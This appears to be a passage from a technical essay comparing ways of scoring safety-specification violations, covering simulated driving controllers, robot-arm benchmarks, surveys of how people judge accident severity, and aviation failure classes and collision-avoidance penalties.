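The recovery pair does compare violations, but only by how long φ is false and how long it then stays true. Suppose φ is "the car is in its lane", and a car leaves its lane for 3 time units, hits a cyclist, then returns and stays for 12. With α = 5 and β = 10, it scores (2, 2), the same as if it had hit no one, even though the cyclist is still injured after φ becomes true again.

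Maximising the score can cause harm. If the car could get back in 2 units by forcing another vehicle off the road, it would score (3, 2), which ranks above a harmless return with (2, 2). After a collision, it may be right for the car to stop and shield the injured person from traffic, but this counts as a slower recovery than driving on.

A designer could include harm in φ, for example by changing it to "the car is in its lane and has not injured anyone". After a collision that injures someone, this can never be true again, so the run gets the score for no recovery, which is (−95, −10) if the collision happens at the start of a recording of 100 units. But the score is the same whether the car injures one person or ten, and a car that stands harmlessly outside its lane for the whole recording also gets it.

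It is better to account for the harm separately:

utility lost = loss from the time in violation + loss from the harm done

The warehouse manager assigns a utility loss of 0.01 to a twenty-minute blockage of the walkway and a loss of 1 to an injury. A robot that injures someone and backs out at the next step recovers much faster than one that blocks an empty walkway for twenty minutes, but it loses a hundred times as much utility. Anyone who sees only the recovery times will choose the wrong robot.

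Adding the two losses assumes that neither affects the other, which isn't always true. If the robot has pinned somebody against a shelf, every extra minute makes the injury worse, so the manager would have to assign a utility to each combination of injury and delay.

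## Simulation experiments that compare probability with graded measures

The examples in which satisfaction probability led to the wrong policy used invented numbers. To test whether a graded measure ranks actual controllers differently, researchers can run each controller many times in a simulator and record how often and how badly it violates a specification. In experiments so far, the rankings do differ, mostly for controllers with similar violation rates. But some of the differences come from how the graded measure works rather than from the violations.

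### Four lane-keeping controllers

The most detailed comparison is in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), by Lars Lindemann and three colleagues. They tested four neural networks that steer a car through a double left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two imitate an expert controller. The other two use barrier functions, which define a set of safe states that the controller is designed to stay within. One controller of each type receives the car's full state. The other imitation controller doesn't receive the car's speed, and the other barrier controller has to use camera images to estimate the car's distance from the planned path.

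Each controller drove 1,000 runs at 20 km/h, starting up to a metre from the path, with random noise in the steering. The two controllers with partial information did badly. The camera-based one stayed within 2.25 metres of the path in 36.4% of runs, and the other in 0.5%. The two full-state controllers are harder to rank. The researchers compared them on five specifications:

- **Whole run:** the car is never more than 2.25 metres from the path.
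- **After 10 s:** the same limit, but only from the tenth second on.
- **Settling:** within 5 seconds, the car comes within 1.25 metres of the path and stays there for 5 seconds.
- **Recovery:** after the tenth second, whenever the car is 1.25 metres or more from the path, it returns within 5 seconds and stays for 5.
- **Heading:** whenever the car is that far out, it points back towards the path within 2 seconds, for at least 1 second.

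In each cell, the imitation controller comes first and the barrier controller second:

| Specification | Share of runs that satisfy it | Mean robustness | Robustness in the tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole run | 0.975 / 0.863 | 0.43 / 0.56 | −0.46 / −1.13 |
| After 10 s | 0.975 / 1 | 0.43 / 0.99 | −0.46 / 0.79 |
| Settling | 1 / 0.998 | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.32 / −0.06 |
| Recovery | 0.703 / 0.974 | 0.05 / 0.05 | −0.25 / −0.06 |
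| Heading | 1 / 1 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.32 |

The table gives sample means, whereas the study reports cautious bounds on the means. The last column is the study's bound on the 95% VaR with its sign reversed, so higher is better. At least 95% of runs should have a robustness value at or above this bound. With only 1,000 runs, the allowance for sampling error is about five percentage points, so the bound is close to the value of the worst run in the sample.

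By every measure, the barrier controller is better after ten seconds and the imitation controller settles better. Over the whole run, the imitation controller has the higher satisfaction probability and the better tail, but the barrier controller has the higher mean robustness. The barrier controller broke the limit only in the first ten seconds, while it was still correcting its initial position, and then stayed well inside it. Its robustness values therefore have a high mean and a long bad tail. The imitation controller's satisfaction rate is the same with and without the first ten seconds, so every run that broke the limit did so after the tenth second. The imitation controller usually had a smaller margin than the barrier controller, but it rarely went far over the limit. The barrier controller's lead in mean robustness is uncertain, because the 99% confidence intervals overlap (0.25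 to 0.61 for the imitation controller and 0.38 to 0.74 for the barrier controller).

On recovery, the barrier controller succeeds in 97% of runs and the imitation controller in 70%, but their mean margins are almost identical. Nearly all the barrier controller's runs pass by a few centimetres. When the imitation controller passes, its margin is about twice as large, which offsets its more frequent failures in the average.

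Neither controller violated the heading specification, so satisfaction probability can't distinguish them. The imitation controller has the larger margin at the 85% and 90% VaR levels, but a few of its runs came much closer to a violation than any of the barrier controller's. A thousand runs without a violation are also still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

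### Why a higher mean robustness may not be better

Mean robustness lets a large margin in one run make up for a violation in another. A pedestrian who stands 2.5 metres from the path is no safer because the car usually passes further away than it needs to.

Two people could care about the whole-run specification in different ways. A passenger might dislike every centimetre of the car's largest deviation equally. That deviation averages 1.82 metres for the imitation controller and 1.69 for the barrier controller, so the passenger prefers the barrier controller. A pedestrian might mind only the distance beyond 2.25 metres. The study's figures imply that this excess averages about 4 centimetres per run for the barrier controller and at most about 1 for the imitation controller, so the pedestrian prefers the imitation controller. Satisfaction probability also ranks the imitation controller higher,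 although it ignores the size of the excess. The difference between the rankings by probability and mean robustness therefore doesn't show that probability misrepresents anyone's preferences.

The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) argues that probabilities and averages can't account for harmful but unlikely events, and recommends tail measures instead. This is a fair criticism of average distance, but average utility can account for such events if utility falls steeply enough as the outcome gets worse.

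The CARLA researchers' theory allows for this by letting users convert robustness into a cost with any increasing function before measuring risk, but the driving experiments don't use one. An increasing cost function keeps the runs in the same order, so it can't reverse a comparison of VaRs, but it can reverse a comparison of means, as it would for the passenger and the pedestrian if each supplied their own function.

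Distance may also be the wrong quantity to convert. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule its own measure of violation, such as the kinetic energy transferred in a collision, and its own risk measure and tolerance. A planner then compares trajectories only by how far their risk exceeds the tolerance.

### Clipped scores and wide bounds

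The CARLA researchers clipped robustness at −1.25, so the score stops falling once the car is 3.5 metres from the path. A car that went ten metres off the path and hit a wall would get the same score as one that strayed 3.5 metres into an empty lane. Like satisfaction probability, the clipped score treats different violations as the same failure, but only beyond 3.5 metres, where differences in harm may be largest.

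The reported tail values for the full-state controllers stay above the floor, so the clipping matters more for the other two. On recovery, the imitation controller with partial information succeeds in 2.6% of runs and the camera-based controller in none, but the camera-based controller has the better mean (−0.87 against −1.05). At least a tenth of the runs for each of these two controllers reached the floor. If the camera-based controller's worst runs went much further off the path, removing the clip could reverse their ranking by mean.

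The researchers clipped the scores because their statistical bounds on the mean and on CVaR, the average over the worst cases, require a limited range. The CVaR bounds were still too wide to use. For the imitation controller over the whole run, the interval for the worst 15% of cases runs from −2.354 to 1.436, a width of 3.79, which is more than the 3.5 range of the clipped scores. In the samples, the imitation controller's worst 15% of runs stayed 9 centimetres inside the limit on average, while the barrier controller's went 29 centimetres over. But distinguishing the controllers with these bounds would take about 100,000 runs per controller instead of 1,000.

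These results distinguish between violations only because the researchers used an approximation. The CARLA study and an earlier version of the work, *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022), use the same definition of risk, based on a distance that is 0 for every violation. Because that distance is hard to compute, both papers estimate it with the ordinary STL robustness value, which grades violations by severity.

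### Robot arms on tables and in kitchens

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison. It tests 24 vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm, and checks each simulated episode against up to eight limits. For example, contact force must stay below 200 newtons, and the robot must not push a bystander object more than 5 millimetres.

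They report the share of episodes that satisfy every applicable limit, and a severity index. For each violated limit, they divide the excess by the gap between the limit and a "severe" level. The severe level for contact force is 400 newtons, so a contact of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and one of 400 or more scores 1. Each episode gets the highest score among its violated limits, or 0 if it violates none, and the index is the average over all episodes. The index therefore equals the violation rate times the mean severity of violations, which is the p·s from the formula for expected utility.

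On tabletop tasks, the two measures mostly agree. Of the 18 models, VLA-Adapter is best on both measures and π0-FAST is worst on both. Only 17 of the 153 pairs of models are ranked in opposite orders. In one of those pairs, OpenVLA-7B is safe in 77.4% of episodes and GR00T-N1.7 in 72.0%, but OpenVLA-7B's violations are severe enough to give it a slightly worse index (0.174 against 0.169).

In simulated kitchens, they disagree more often. Four models faced the same tasks and starting positions, 900 episodes each:

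| Model | Safe episodes | Violation rate p | Mean severity s | Severity index p·s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLDX-1 | 53.1% | 0.469 | 0.47 | 0.222 |
| π0.5 | 51.2% | 0.488 | 0.40 | 0.195 |
| π0 | 44.1% | 0.559 | 0.57 | 0.318 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 40.7% | 0.593 | 0.45 | 0.268 |

RLDX-1 has the most safe episodes, but π0.5 has the best index. π0 is safe more often than GR00T-N1.5 but has a worse index, because its violations are 26% more severe and only 6% less frequent. These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because with 900 episodes per model, differences of 1.9 and 3.4 percentage points in the safety rate could easily be due to chance. The models may not differ in how often they violate the limits, in which case their ranking on the index depends on severity.

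The safety rate also depends heavily on the threshold the designers choose. Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons raises the average kitchen safety rate from 49% to 77%. The model with the best safety rate changes in all five sets of tasks, while the model with the best severity index changes in only two.

The index also clips violations at a maximum score of 1. On tabletop tasks, about 40% of the episodes that complete the task unsafely get that score, so the index can't rank them against each other. Any collision of the arm with itself also scores 1. Fan and colleagues warn that the severe levels for different limits don't represent equal harm. For example, a cup tilted by 30 degrees and a blow of 400 newtons both score 1, but their consequences may differ greatly.

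Measuring duration instead would change which violations look serious, making spilling a drink look much worse than slamming a bottle into a shelf. Excess force typically lasts between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, while a held object that tilts too far in the kitchen typically stays tilted for almost three seconds.

Another benchmark, *SafeManip* (2026), ranks models in the same order whether it uses the share of episodes with a violation or the number of violations per occasion on which a rule applied. Both measure frequency, so their agreement doesn't show that a measure of severity would produce the same ranking.

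### Violations left after retraining

Optimising for satisfaction probability may make the remaining violations worse, and two of the 2025–26 studies provide some evidence on this. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, played the part of a regulator who tests a robot controller without seeing inside it. They ran a driving agent 100 times in the video game *Mario Kart*, reported how it broke three rules, changed its rewards and retrained it:

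| Rule | Satisfied, before → after | Average violation, before → after | Worst violation, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep to the speed limit | 30% → 83% | −11.45 → −5.25 | −12 → −10 |
| Return to the track within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 | −19 → −19 |
| Don't accelerate in sharp turns | 87% → 95% | −1.56 → −2.13 | −2.14 → −2.14 |

For the speed limit, every measure improved. For sharp turns, violations became rarer but deeper on average. The figures are consistent with retraining having removed eight mild violations and left five severe ones. The average depth per run, counting satisfying runs as 0, still fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Someone whose losses are proportional to depth would therefore prefer the retrained agent, but someone who minds only the severe violations may have gained nothing.

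The track rule shows that a robustness value doesn't always grade violations. The average and worst values are both −19, so every violation gets the same score. The formula checks only whether the car is on the track, so a car that returns one step late scores the same as one that never returns.

Fan and colleagues also retrained a model, π0.5, on pairs of successful episodes, one safe and one unsafe. The labels were pass-or-fail, with no information about severity. Over three training runs, the average safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, and the severity index fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The mean severity of the remaining violations also fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.65. Training on pass-or-fail labels therefore doesn't have to make the remaining violations worse, at least when the safe and unsafe episodes come from the same model and no safe option requires a gamble.

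*CSPO* (2026), which presents a method for safe reinforcement learning, reports how often training exceeds a cost limit and how quickly it recovers. The method does well on both measures, though it doesn't always recover fastest. The paper counts training rounds in which the average cost exceeded the limit, so the results don't show how quickly a trained robot corrects a mistake.

### What simulated severities leave out

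Measures of severity depend on extreme readings, which simulators often get wrong. Fan and colleagues note that their simulator computes contact once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tests a detector for errors in simulated contact on 4,800 episodes from the RoboLab benchmark. The detector flagged 15.9% of the episodes. About 26% of those flags were correct, and the detector caught 84% of the faulty episodes, which implies that about one episode in twenty contained an error. An average over the worst 5% of runs could therefore consist largely of errors. Discarding the most extreme readings wouldn't solve this, because when a rule flags the same share of episodes by picking those with the fastest movements, only 20% of its flags are correct.

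People in a simulation also have to react realistically. Wongpiromsarn points out that pedestrians are more likely to step out when a car slows down near a crosswalk. A simulator that leaves this out would give wrong estimates of how often and how badly the car violates a rule. Fan and colleagues' simulated kitchens contain no people, so their results can't include injuries to bystanders.

Even a perfect simulator would show only what happens, without showing how much anyone minds. It can, however, narrow down the preferences that matter. Suppose that a violation costs a household a fixed amount c, simply because the robot broke a limit, plus its severity score. The expected losses from the two least safe models in the kitchen table are

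π0: 0.559c + 0.318

GR00T-N1.5: 0.593c + 0.268

π0 is the better choice only if c is above about 1.5, which means that the mere fact of a violation is worse than the whole difference between just touching the limit and reaching the severe level. None of these experiments asked anyone whether it is.

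## How people judge violations of different severity

Researchers have asked people questions like this, mostly about cars and trains. The answers rarely fit a utility that only records whether the specification was satisfied, but they change with the wording, and some people refuse to answer.

### Rulebooks and driving videos

A self-driving car sometimes can't obey every rule at once. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the company nuTonomy handled such conflicts. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they write that a score that can only be 0 or 1 is "not very useful in practice", so they score the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. A car that has to speed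 for a good reason then does so as briefly as it can. The score for a collision with a person is the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body.

The rules are also ranked, much like the specifications in Halder and colleagues' planner, so the car will cross a double line to avoid hitting an obstacle.

Engineers chose those scores and priorities. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, checked a rulebook against the choices of 65 people with driving experience in North America. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic situations, showed people pairs of drives through the same situation, and asked which drive in each pair was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

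The rulebook had 14 rules. On average a drive broke four of them, and only about 4% of drives broke none. A yes-or-no score for obeying all 14 can separate two drives only if one broke no rules and the other broke at least one. If drives that broke none appeared in pairs as often as the others, the score could separate at most about 8% of pairs. But in 45% of pairs, more than 90% of choices favored the same drive, so people often had strong preferences between two drives that both broke rules.

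Some of these preferences depended on which rule the car broke. In one pair, the car hit another vehicle in one drive and a pedestrian in the other, and 29 of 34 people preferred the drive in which it hit the vehicle. Others depended on how badly the car broke a rule. In another pair, the car drove far too close to a vehicle on its right in one drive and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. All 14 people preferred the second drive, even though it broke a higher-priority rule.

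Helou and colleagues also trained several models to predict the choices from the violation scores. The table shows how often two of them, and the rulebook, picked the drive that the crowd as a whole rated higher:

| Model | All pairs | Pairs with least agreement | Pairs with most agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
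| Rulebook, with a decision tree for pairs it can't rank | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |

Without the decision tree, the rulebook couldn't rank 118 pairs and ranked 78.9% of the rest correctly. The median participant agreed with the crowd's ratings 84.1% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. All the models had information about the degree of each violation, so their accuracy doesn't show how much that information helped.

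The rulebook's strict priorities gave the wrong ranking for the car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side, and Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher-priority rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. Some of the rulebook's limits were also wrong. By those limits, one car passed too close to a pedestrian off the road, but all 14 people preferred it to a car that changed lanes to leave more room. In another pair, 33 of 34 people preferred the drive with the larger breach of the rule about distance from pedestrians on the road, apparently because the other car was going much faster. However, the random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better than hitting the vehicle, a mistake that the rulebook's priorities rule out.

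In *ScenicRules*, a set of driving tests, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) normally score a car's distance from other vehicles by its worst breach, but they also offer a version that adds up all the breaches. Scoring by the worst breach ranks a car that follows slightly too closely for the whole journey above one that makes a single very close pass, while adding up the breaches can reverse that ranking.

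These choices show how people rank violations, but not how they would choose between risks of them, because the outcome in every video was certain. The participants also judged as drivers, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Pedestrians may care more about distance from vehicles. In the survey *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), respondents tended to want a slow passenger cart to stay as far as possible from pedestrians' paths, to reduce the risk of injury. A pedestrian who wants this has a reason to care about G ¬walkway even if a brief entry onto the walkway does no harm in itself.

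### One accident with thirty deaths

Risk analysts have often scored an accident with N deaths as N^α, usually with α above 1, so that one large accident counts as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. A specification that forbids fatal accidents implicitly sets α to 0, because it counts every fatal accident as one violation, however many people die.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, tested the usual assumption for the London Underground, where a fire had killed 31 people in 1987. They asked 222 people whether 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25–30 deaths in separate accidents. 20% agreed and 67% disagreed. Given a choice between preventing that many deaths in large accidents or in small ones, 23% chose the large accidents, 46% chose the small ones, and 31% rated the two equally.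 These details come from Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*.

The researchers then asked how many deaths in small accidents would balance the deaths in large ones. On average, people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later revised this to 0.79, because averaging ratios can be misleading. Suppose half of a group thinks deaths in large accidents are twice as bad as deaths in small ones, and the other half thinks the reverse. The large-to-small ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. The small-to-large ratios also average 1.25, so each kind of death appears worse than the other. The revised method gives each person's worse case a score of 1 and the other case a fraction of 1, then averages the scores for each case before taking their ratio, which is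 1 in this example. Averaging stakeholders' severity ratios creates the same problem.

Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, had people choose between different combinations of accident frequency and deaths on the road. The estimated α was 0.84. The table extends that estimate to thirty deaths, although the choices involved much smaller numbers:

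| Way of scoring | Small accidents (one death each) as bad as one with 30 deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Number of deaths (α = 1) | 30 |
| Underground survey, original average | 29 |
| Underground survey, revised average | 24 |
| Road-accident choices (α = 0.84) | 17 |
| Yes-or-no specification (α = 0) | 1 |

People in these studies did not give a death more weight when it happened in a large accident, and some gave it less. But they came much closer to counting deaths than to counting fatal accidents.

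Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed 19 results on choices about loss of life. In 13 of them, people preferred risking many deaths at once to having the same expected number of deaths spread more evenly. Three showed the opposite, and three were mixed. One of the exceptions is *Equity and Public Risk* (1982), in which 100 of 118 people preferred one certain death in a group of 100 to giving each member an independent 1% risk of dying. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

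A function of the number of deaths may not be the right way to describe these preferences. *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* reports experiments in which people tended to choose risky rescues. A utility function that explains this would make each further life matter less as the number in danger grows, but people's willingness to save one more life didn't fall in that way. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue against using any function of the number of deaths alone, partly because an accident can be a sign of further trouble. A small collision that reveals a fault in every robot of the same model may alarm people more than a larger one with a known and isolated cause.

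That makes these results harder to apply to single traces. In the Underground study, many people doubted that spending money could prevent large accidents, whose causes are hard to predict. Their answers therefore reflect both how bad they thought each accident would be and which programme they believed would work. To find the utility of a trace, an interviewer has to specify what happens and how likely it is, and ask only about preferences.

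### Asking the manager

A standard gamble, which compares a certain outcome with a lottery between the best and worst, does this. The interviewer could ask the warehouse manager:

> For the next run, you can use a robot that will certainly block the walkway for twenty minutes, or one that has a 1 in 10 chance of injuring someone and will otherwise stay out of the walkway. Which do you choose?

She chooses the blockage. When the interviewer lowers the chance of injury to 1 in 1,000, she chooses the gamble. She chooses the blockage again at 1 in 50 and the gamble at 1 in 200. At 1 in 100 she can't decide, so the utility of a long blockage is 0.99.

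Her threshold for a brief entry, a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, is hard to imagine. The interviewer can use a long blockage as the bad outcome instead. If she is indifferent between a certain brief entry and a 1 in 100 chance of a long blockage, the utility of a brief entry is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999

Linking questions in this way can multiply errors. In a 1997 British study described by Jones-Lee and Spackman, researchers estimated how much money people would give up to reduce their risk of death. They made one estimate using a single non-fatal injury as an intermediate step and another using a chain of two. The two estimates should have been about the same, but the average from the chain was about eight times as high. It was still 60–70% higher after the researchers removed the 15 highest answers.

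Asking directly about tiny probabilities isn't reliable either. In an earlier British survey from 1991, people would pay only about 20% more to reduce their risk of an injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. A manager who responded like this would barely distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury from a 3 in 10,000 chance, although the two chances imply severities that differ by a factor of three.

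Describing the same risk over many runs may help. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, argue that people neglect seat belts partly because they consider one trip at a time, and the risk on one trip seems too small to worry about. If the warehouse makes 100 runs a day, a chance of 1 in 10,000 per run means an injury about every 100 days. A manager who accepts the risk when it is described per run but rejects it when it is described as an injury every 100 days hasn't yet settled on a utility.

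Wording can even reverse people's attitude to risk. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told how many people would be saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but 78% chose the gamble when the same options were described by how many would die. People might therefore answer a question about how often the robot keeps the walkway clear more cautiously than one about how often it blocks the walkway. Rheinberger and Treich report that in James Druckman's version of the experiment, 43% chose the certain option when told both the deaths and the lives saved, about midway between his results for the two separate descriptions. An interviewer could likewise state both the violations and the successes.

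### Refusing to trade

In the 1991 survey, 409 people imagined a road injury and a treatment that would either cure it at once or kill them. For an injury with a slow but full recovery, 75% would accept no risk of death, and for one that caused some permanent disability, 41% would accept none.

If we take a refusal literally, the injury has the same utility as full health. In the same way, a manager who accepts no chance of an injury to avoid a long blockage gives the blockage a utility of 1, the same as a run with no entry. If she also refuses to gamble to avoid a brief entry, the brief entry has a utility of 1 too. Her utility is then yes-or-no, but it corresponds to the specification G ¬collision rather than G ¬walkway. This utility still misrepresents her, because she prefers a brief entry to a long blockage. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can represent both that preference and her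 refusal.

Some people may have refused because the question contrasted a risk with complete safety. The 1997 study used a similar injury, but both treatments carried a risk of death. One had a 1 in 1,000 risk and otherwise left the patient with the injury, while the other had a higher risk but otherwise cured them. Only 16 of 167 people refused any extra risk. The studies also differed in other ways, including who conducted the interviews, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

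The interviewer could ask the manager about two robots. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone and otherwise causes a long blockage. The second injures someone with probability p and otherwise stays out of the walkway. If b is the utility of a long blockage, she is indifferent when

0.999 × b = 1 − p

An answer of 11 in 1,000 gives b = 0.99, as before. She is more likely to answer this version, because neither robot is perfectly safe.

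### Absolute prohibitions

Some people will still refuse, perhaps on principle. According to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), some experts regard following traffic rules as a "societal duty and moral baseline". Someone might similarly hold that a robot must never hit a person, however much time that would save. A weighted sum contradicts this view, because enough punctual deliveries would outweigh an injury. Under a yes-or-no limit on injuries, faster deliveries can't make up for exceeding the limit.

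But a person can hold this view without thinking that all collisions are equally bad. Censi and colleagues don't treat any outcome as infeasible, because a car may have only terrible options and must still choose the least bad one. Their rulebooks can rank the rule against hitting people above every other rule and still score each collision by its energy, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone brakes as hard as it can.

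Probability is a harder problem for absolute prohibitions. Any robot that drives near people has some chance of hitting one, so prohibiting every such chance would rule out using the robot at all. Using it therefore requires a rule for comparing small chances. One option is to give strict priority to minimizing the probability of a collision, but this again allows any number of blockages for a tiny reduction in that probability.

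The other option is a cap, such as one collision in a million runs. A robot that just meets this cap and makes 100,000 runs a year has a 9.5% chance of hitting someone during the year. Someone must also decide what counts as a run. If the robot's risk were 1.5 in a million per trip, spread evenly over the journey, the operator could meet the cap by logging each trip as two runs.

Choosing a cap also reveals something about how the manager weighs injuries against blockages, a comparison the prohibition was meant to avoid. Suppose she allows one injury per million runs, and halving that limit would cause 1,000 more long blockages over those runs. If she keeps the limit, she accepts half an injury, on average, to avoid 1,000 blockages. Under expected utility, that makes sense only if she considers an injury at most 2,000 times as bad as a long blockage.

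## How engineers count failures in aircraft, cars and AI agents

Aviation regulators also use caps, but they set a stricter one for each worse class of failure. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and publishes guidance for manufacturers. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) covers large airplanes and sorts failures by their effects:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
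| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | inconvenience to passengers | no limit |
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | much more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

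The limits are approximate. For the two worst classes, an estimate up to three times the limit can still pass.

Each class is a yes-or-no property, since a failure either has catastrophic effects or doesn't. Using several properties prevents the worst mistakes of counting all failures together. Suppose one design has a major failure every 200,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one every two billion, while another has only catastrophic failures, once every 100 million hours. The second design fails 500 times less often, but the FAA's limits allow only the first.

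From "minor" onwards, each limit is a hundredth of the one before. If every class contributed the same expected loss at its limit, a failure in each class would have to be 100 times as bad as one in the class before, and a catastrophic failure a million times as bad as a minor one. But the limits apply separately, unlike weights in a sum, so a manufacturer can't make up for too many catastrophic failures by having fewer minor ones.

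The classes also reflect the crew's ability to recover. A failure is minor if handling it is well within the crew's capabilities, and hazardous if it leaves them too overloaded to do their jobs reliably. However, the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the crew can recognise the problem and responding doesn't overload them, analysts may assume that they respond correctly. A failure's class can therefore depend on a recovery whose probability nobody has calculated.

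Each class still groups unequal failures together. An accident that kills two people is classed as catastrophic, as is one that kills three hundred. The choice of unit also affects whether a fault meets the limit. Engineers normally divide the probability of a failure during a typical flight by the length of the flight. If a fault causes a crash in six landings out of a billion, a passenger faces the same risk at each landing however long the flight is. But the fault's rate is 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour on one-hour flights, which is over the limit, and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour on ten-hour flights, which is under it.

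Nobody can confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by counting accidents. Being 95% confident of that rate would require about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*), so this would take them 40 years. Manufacturers have to rely on analysis instead, and the FAA doesn't fully trust the resulting numbers. With narrow exceptions, it forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, whatever the calculated probability.

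It also limits some failures that do no harm by themselves. If a backup system breaks without anyone noticing, nothing happens until the main system breaks too. One acceptable safeguard is to multiply the failure rate by the time the failure could stay hidden, and keep the result below 1/1000. A backup that breaks once in a million flight hours would need a check at least every thousand hours.

### Near mid-air collisions

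Engineers who test collision-avoidance systems usually measure safety with a single count, the number of near mid-air collisions. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. An actual collision and a miss by 90 feet each count as one.

Counting near mid-air collisions lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point, without modeling its shape. It also gives more reliable statistics than counting actual collisions, which are very rare even in simulation, as *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems* (2020) explains.

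Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision. A rough calculation shows why. Treat two airliners as boxes 120 feet wide and 20 feet tall, flying straight at each other. They touch if their centres are within 120 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically, which is a window of 240 by 40 feet. The window for a near mid-air collision is 1,000 by 200 feet. If every position in the larger window is equally likely, the chance of a collision is

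(240 × 40) / (1,000 × 200) ≈ 0.05

The same calculation gives about 1 in 17,000 for two drones 3 feet wide and 1 foot tall. The event is therefore much less serious for small drones, and some researchers have proposed smaller windows for them.

The standard safety measure for a collision avoidance system is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) used millions of simulated encounters to estimate a ratio of 3.60% for TCAS, the system that large airliners have carried since the 1990s, and 1.48% for an early version of its successor, ACAS X.

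They also gave a separate figure for near mid-air collisions that a system causes by giving bad advice, so that these weren't hidden in the overall ratio. These "induced" events were 1.62% of the number of near mid-air collisions that would occur without a system for TCAS, and 0.81% for ACAS X. This distinguishes events by cause, but distinguishing them by severity would still require a separate count of collisions.

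The risk ratio ranks two systems correctly if the same share of their near mid-air collisions are actual collisions. This is plausible if chance decides where in the window the aircraft end up. It could fail if one system often gives late instructions that steer aircraft towards the same altitude. If one system left 100 near mid-air collisions, 5 of which were actual collisions, and another left 80, 8 of which were actual collisions, the second would have the better risk ratio but more deaths.

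US authorities once graded near midair collisions by how hazardous they were. *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, a table of government statistics, classes an event as critical if only chance prevented a collision. Between 1985 and 1993, all reported events fell by two thirds, from 758 to 254, while critical ones fell by four fifths, from 180 to 35. The total understated the improvement if pilots' reporting habits didn't change.

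### How ACAS X weighs alerts against collisions

A collision-avoidance system that only minimised near mid-air collisions would alert pilots constantly. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) notes that too many alerts can lead pilots to ignore them, or send an aircraft into the path of a third one. So ACAS X gives each event a penalty and minimises the expected total. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision and small for an instruction to the pilots (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). ACAS X also penalises telling pilots to climb or descend faster and reversing an instruction.

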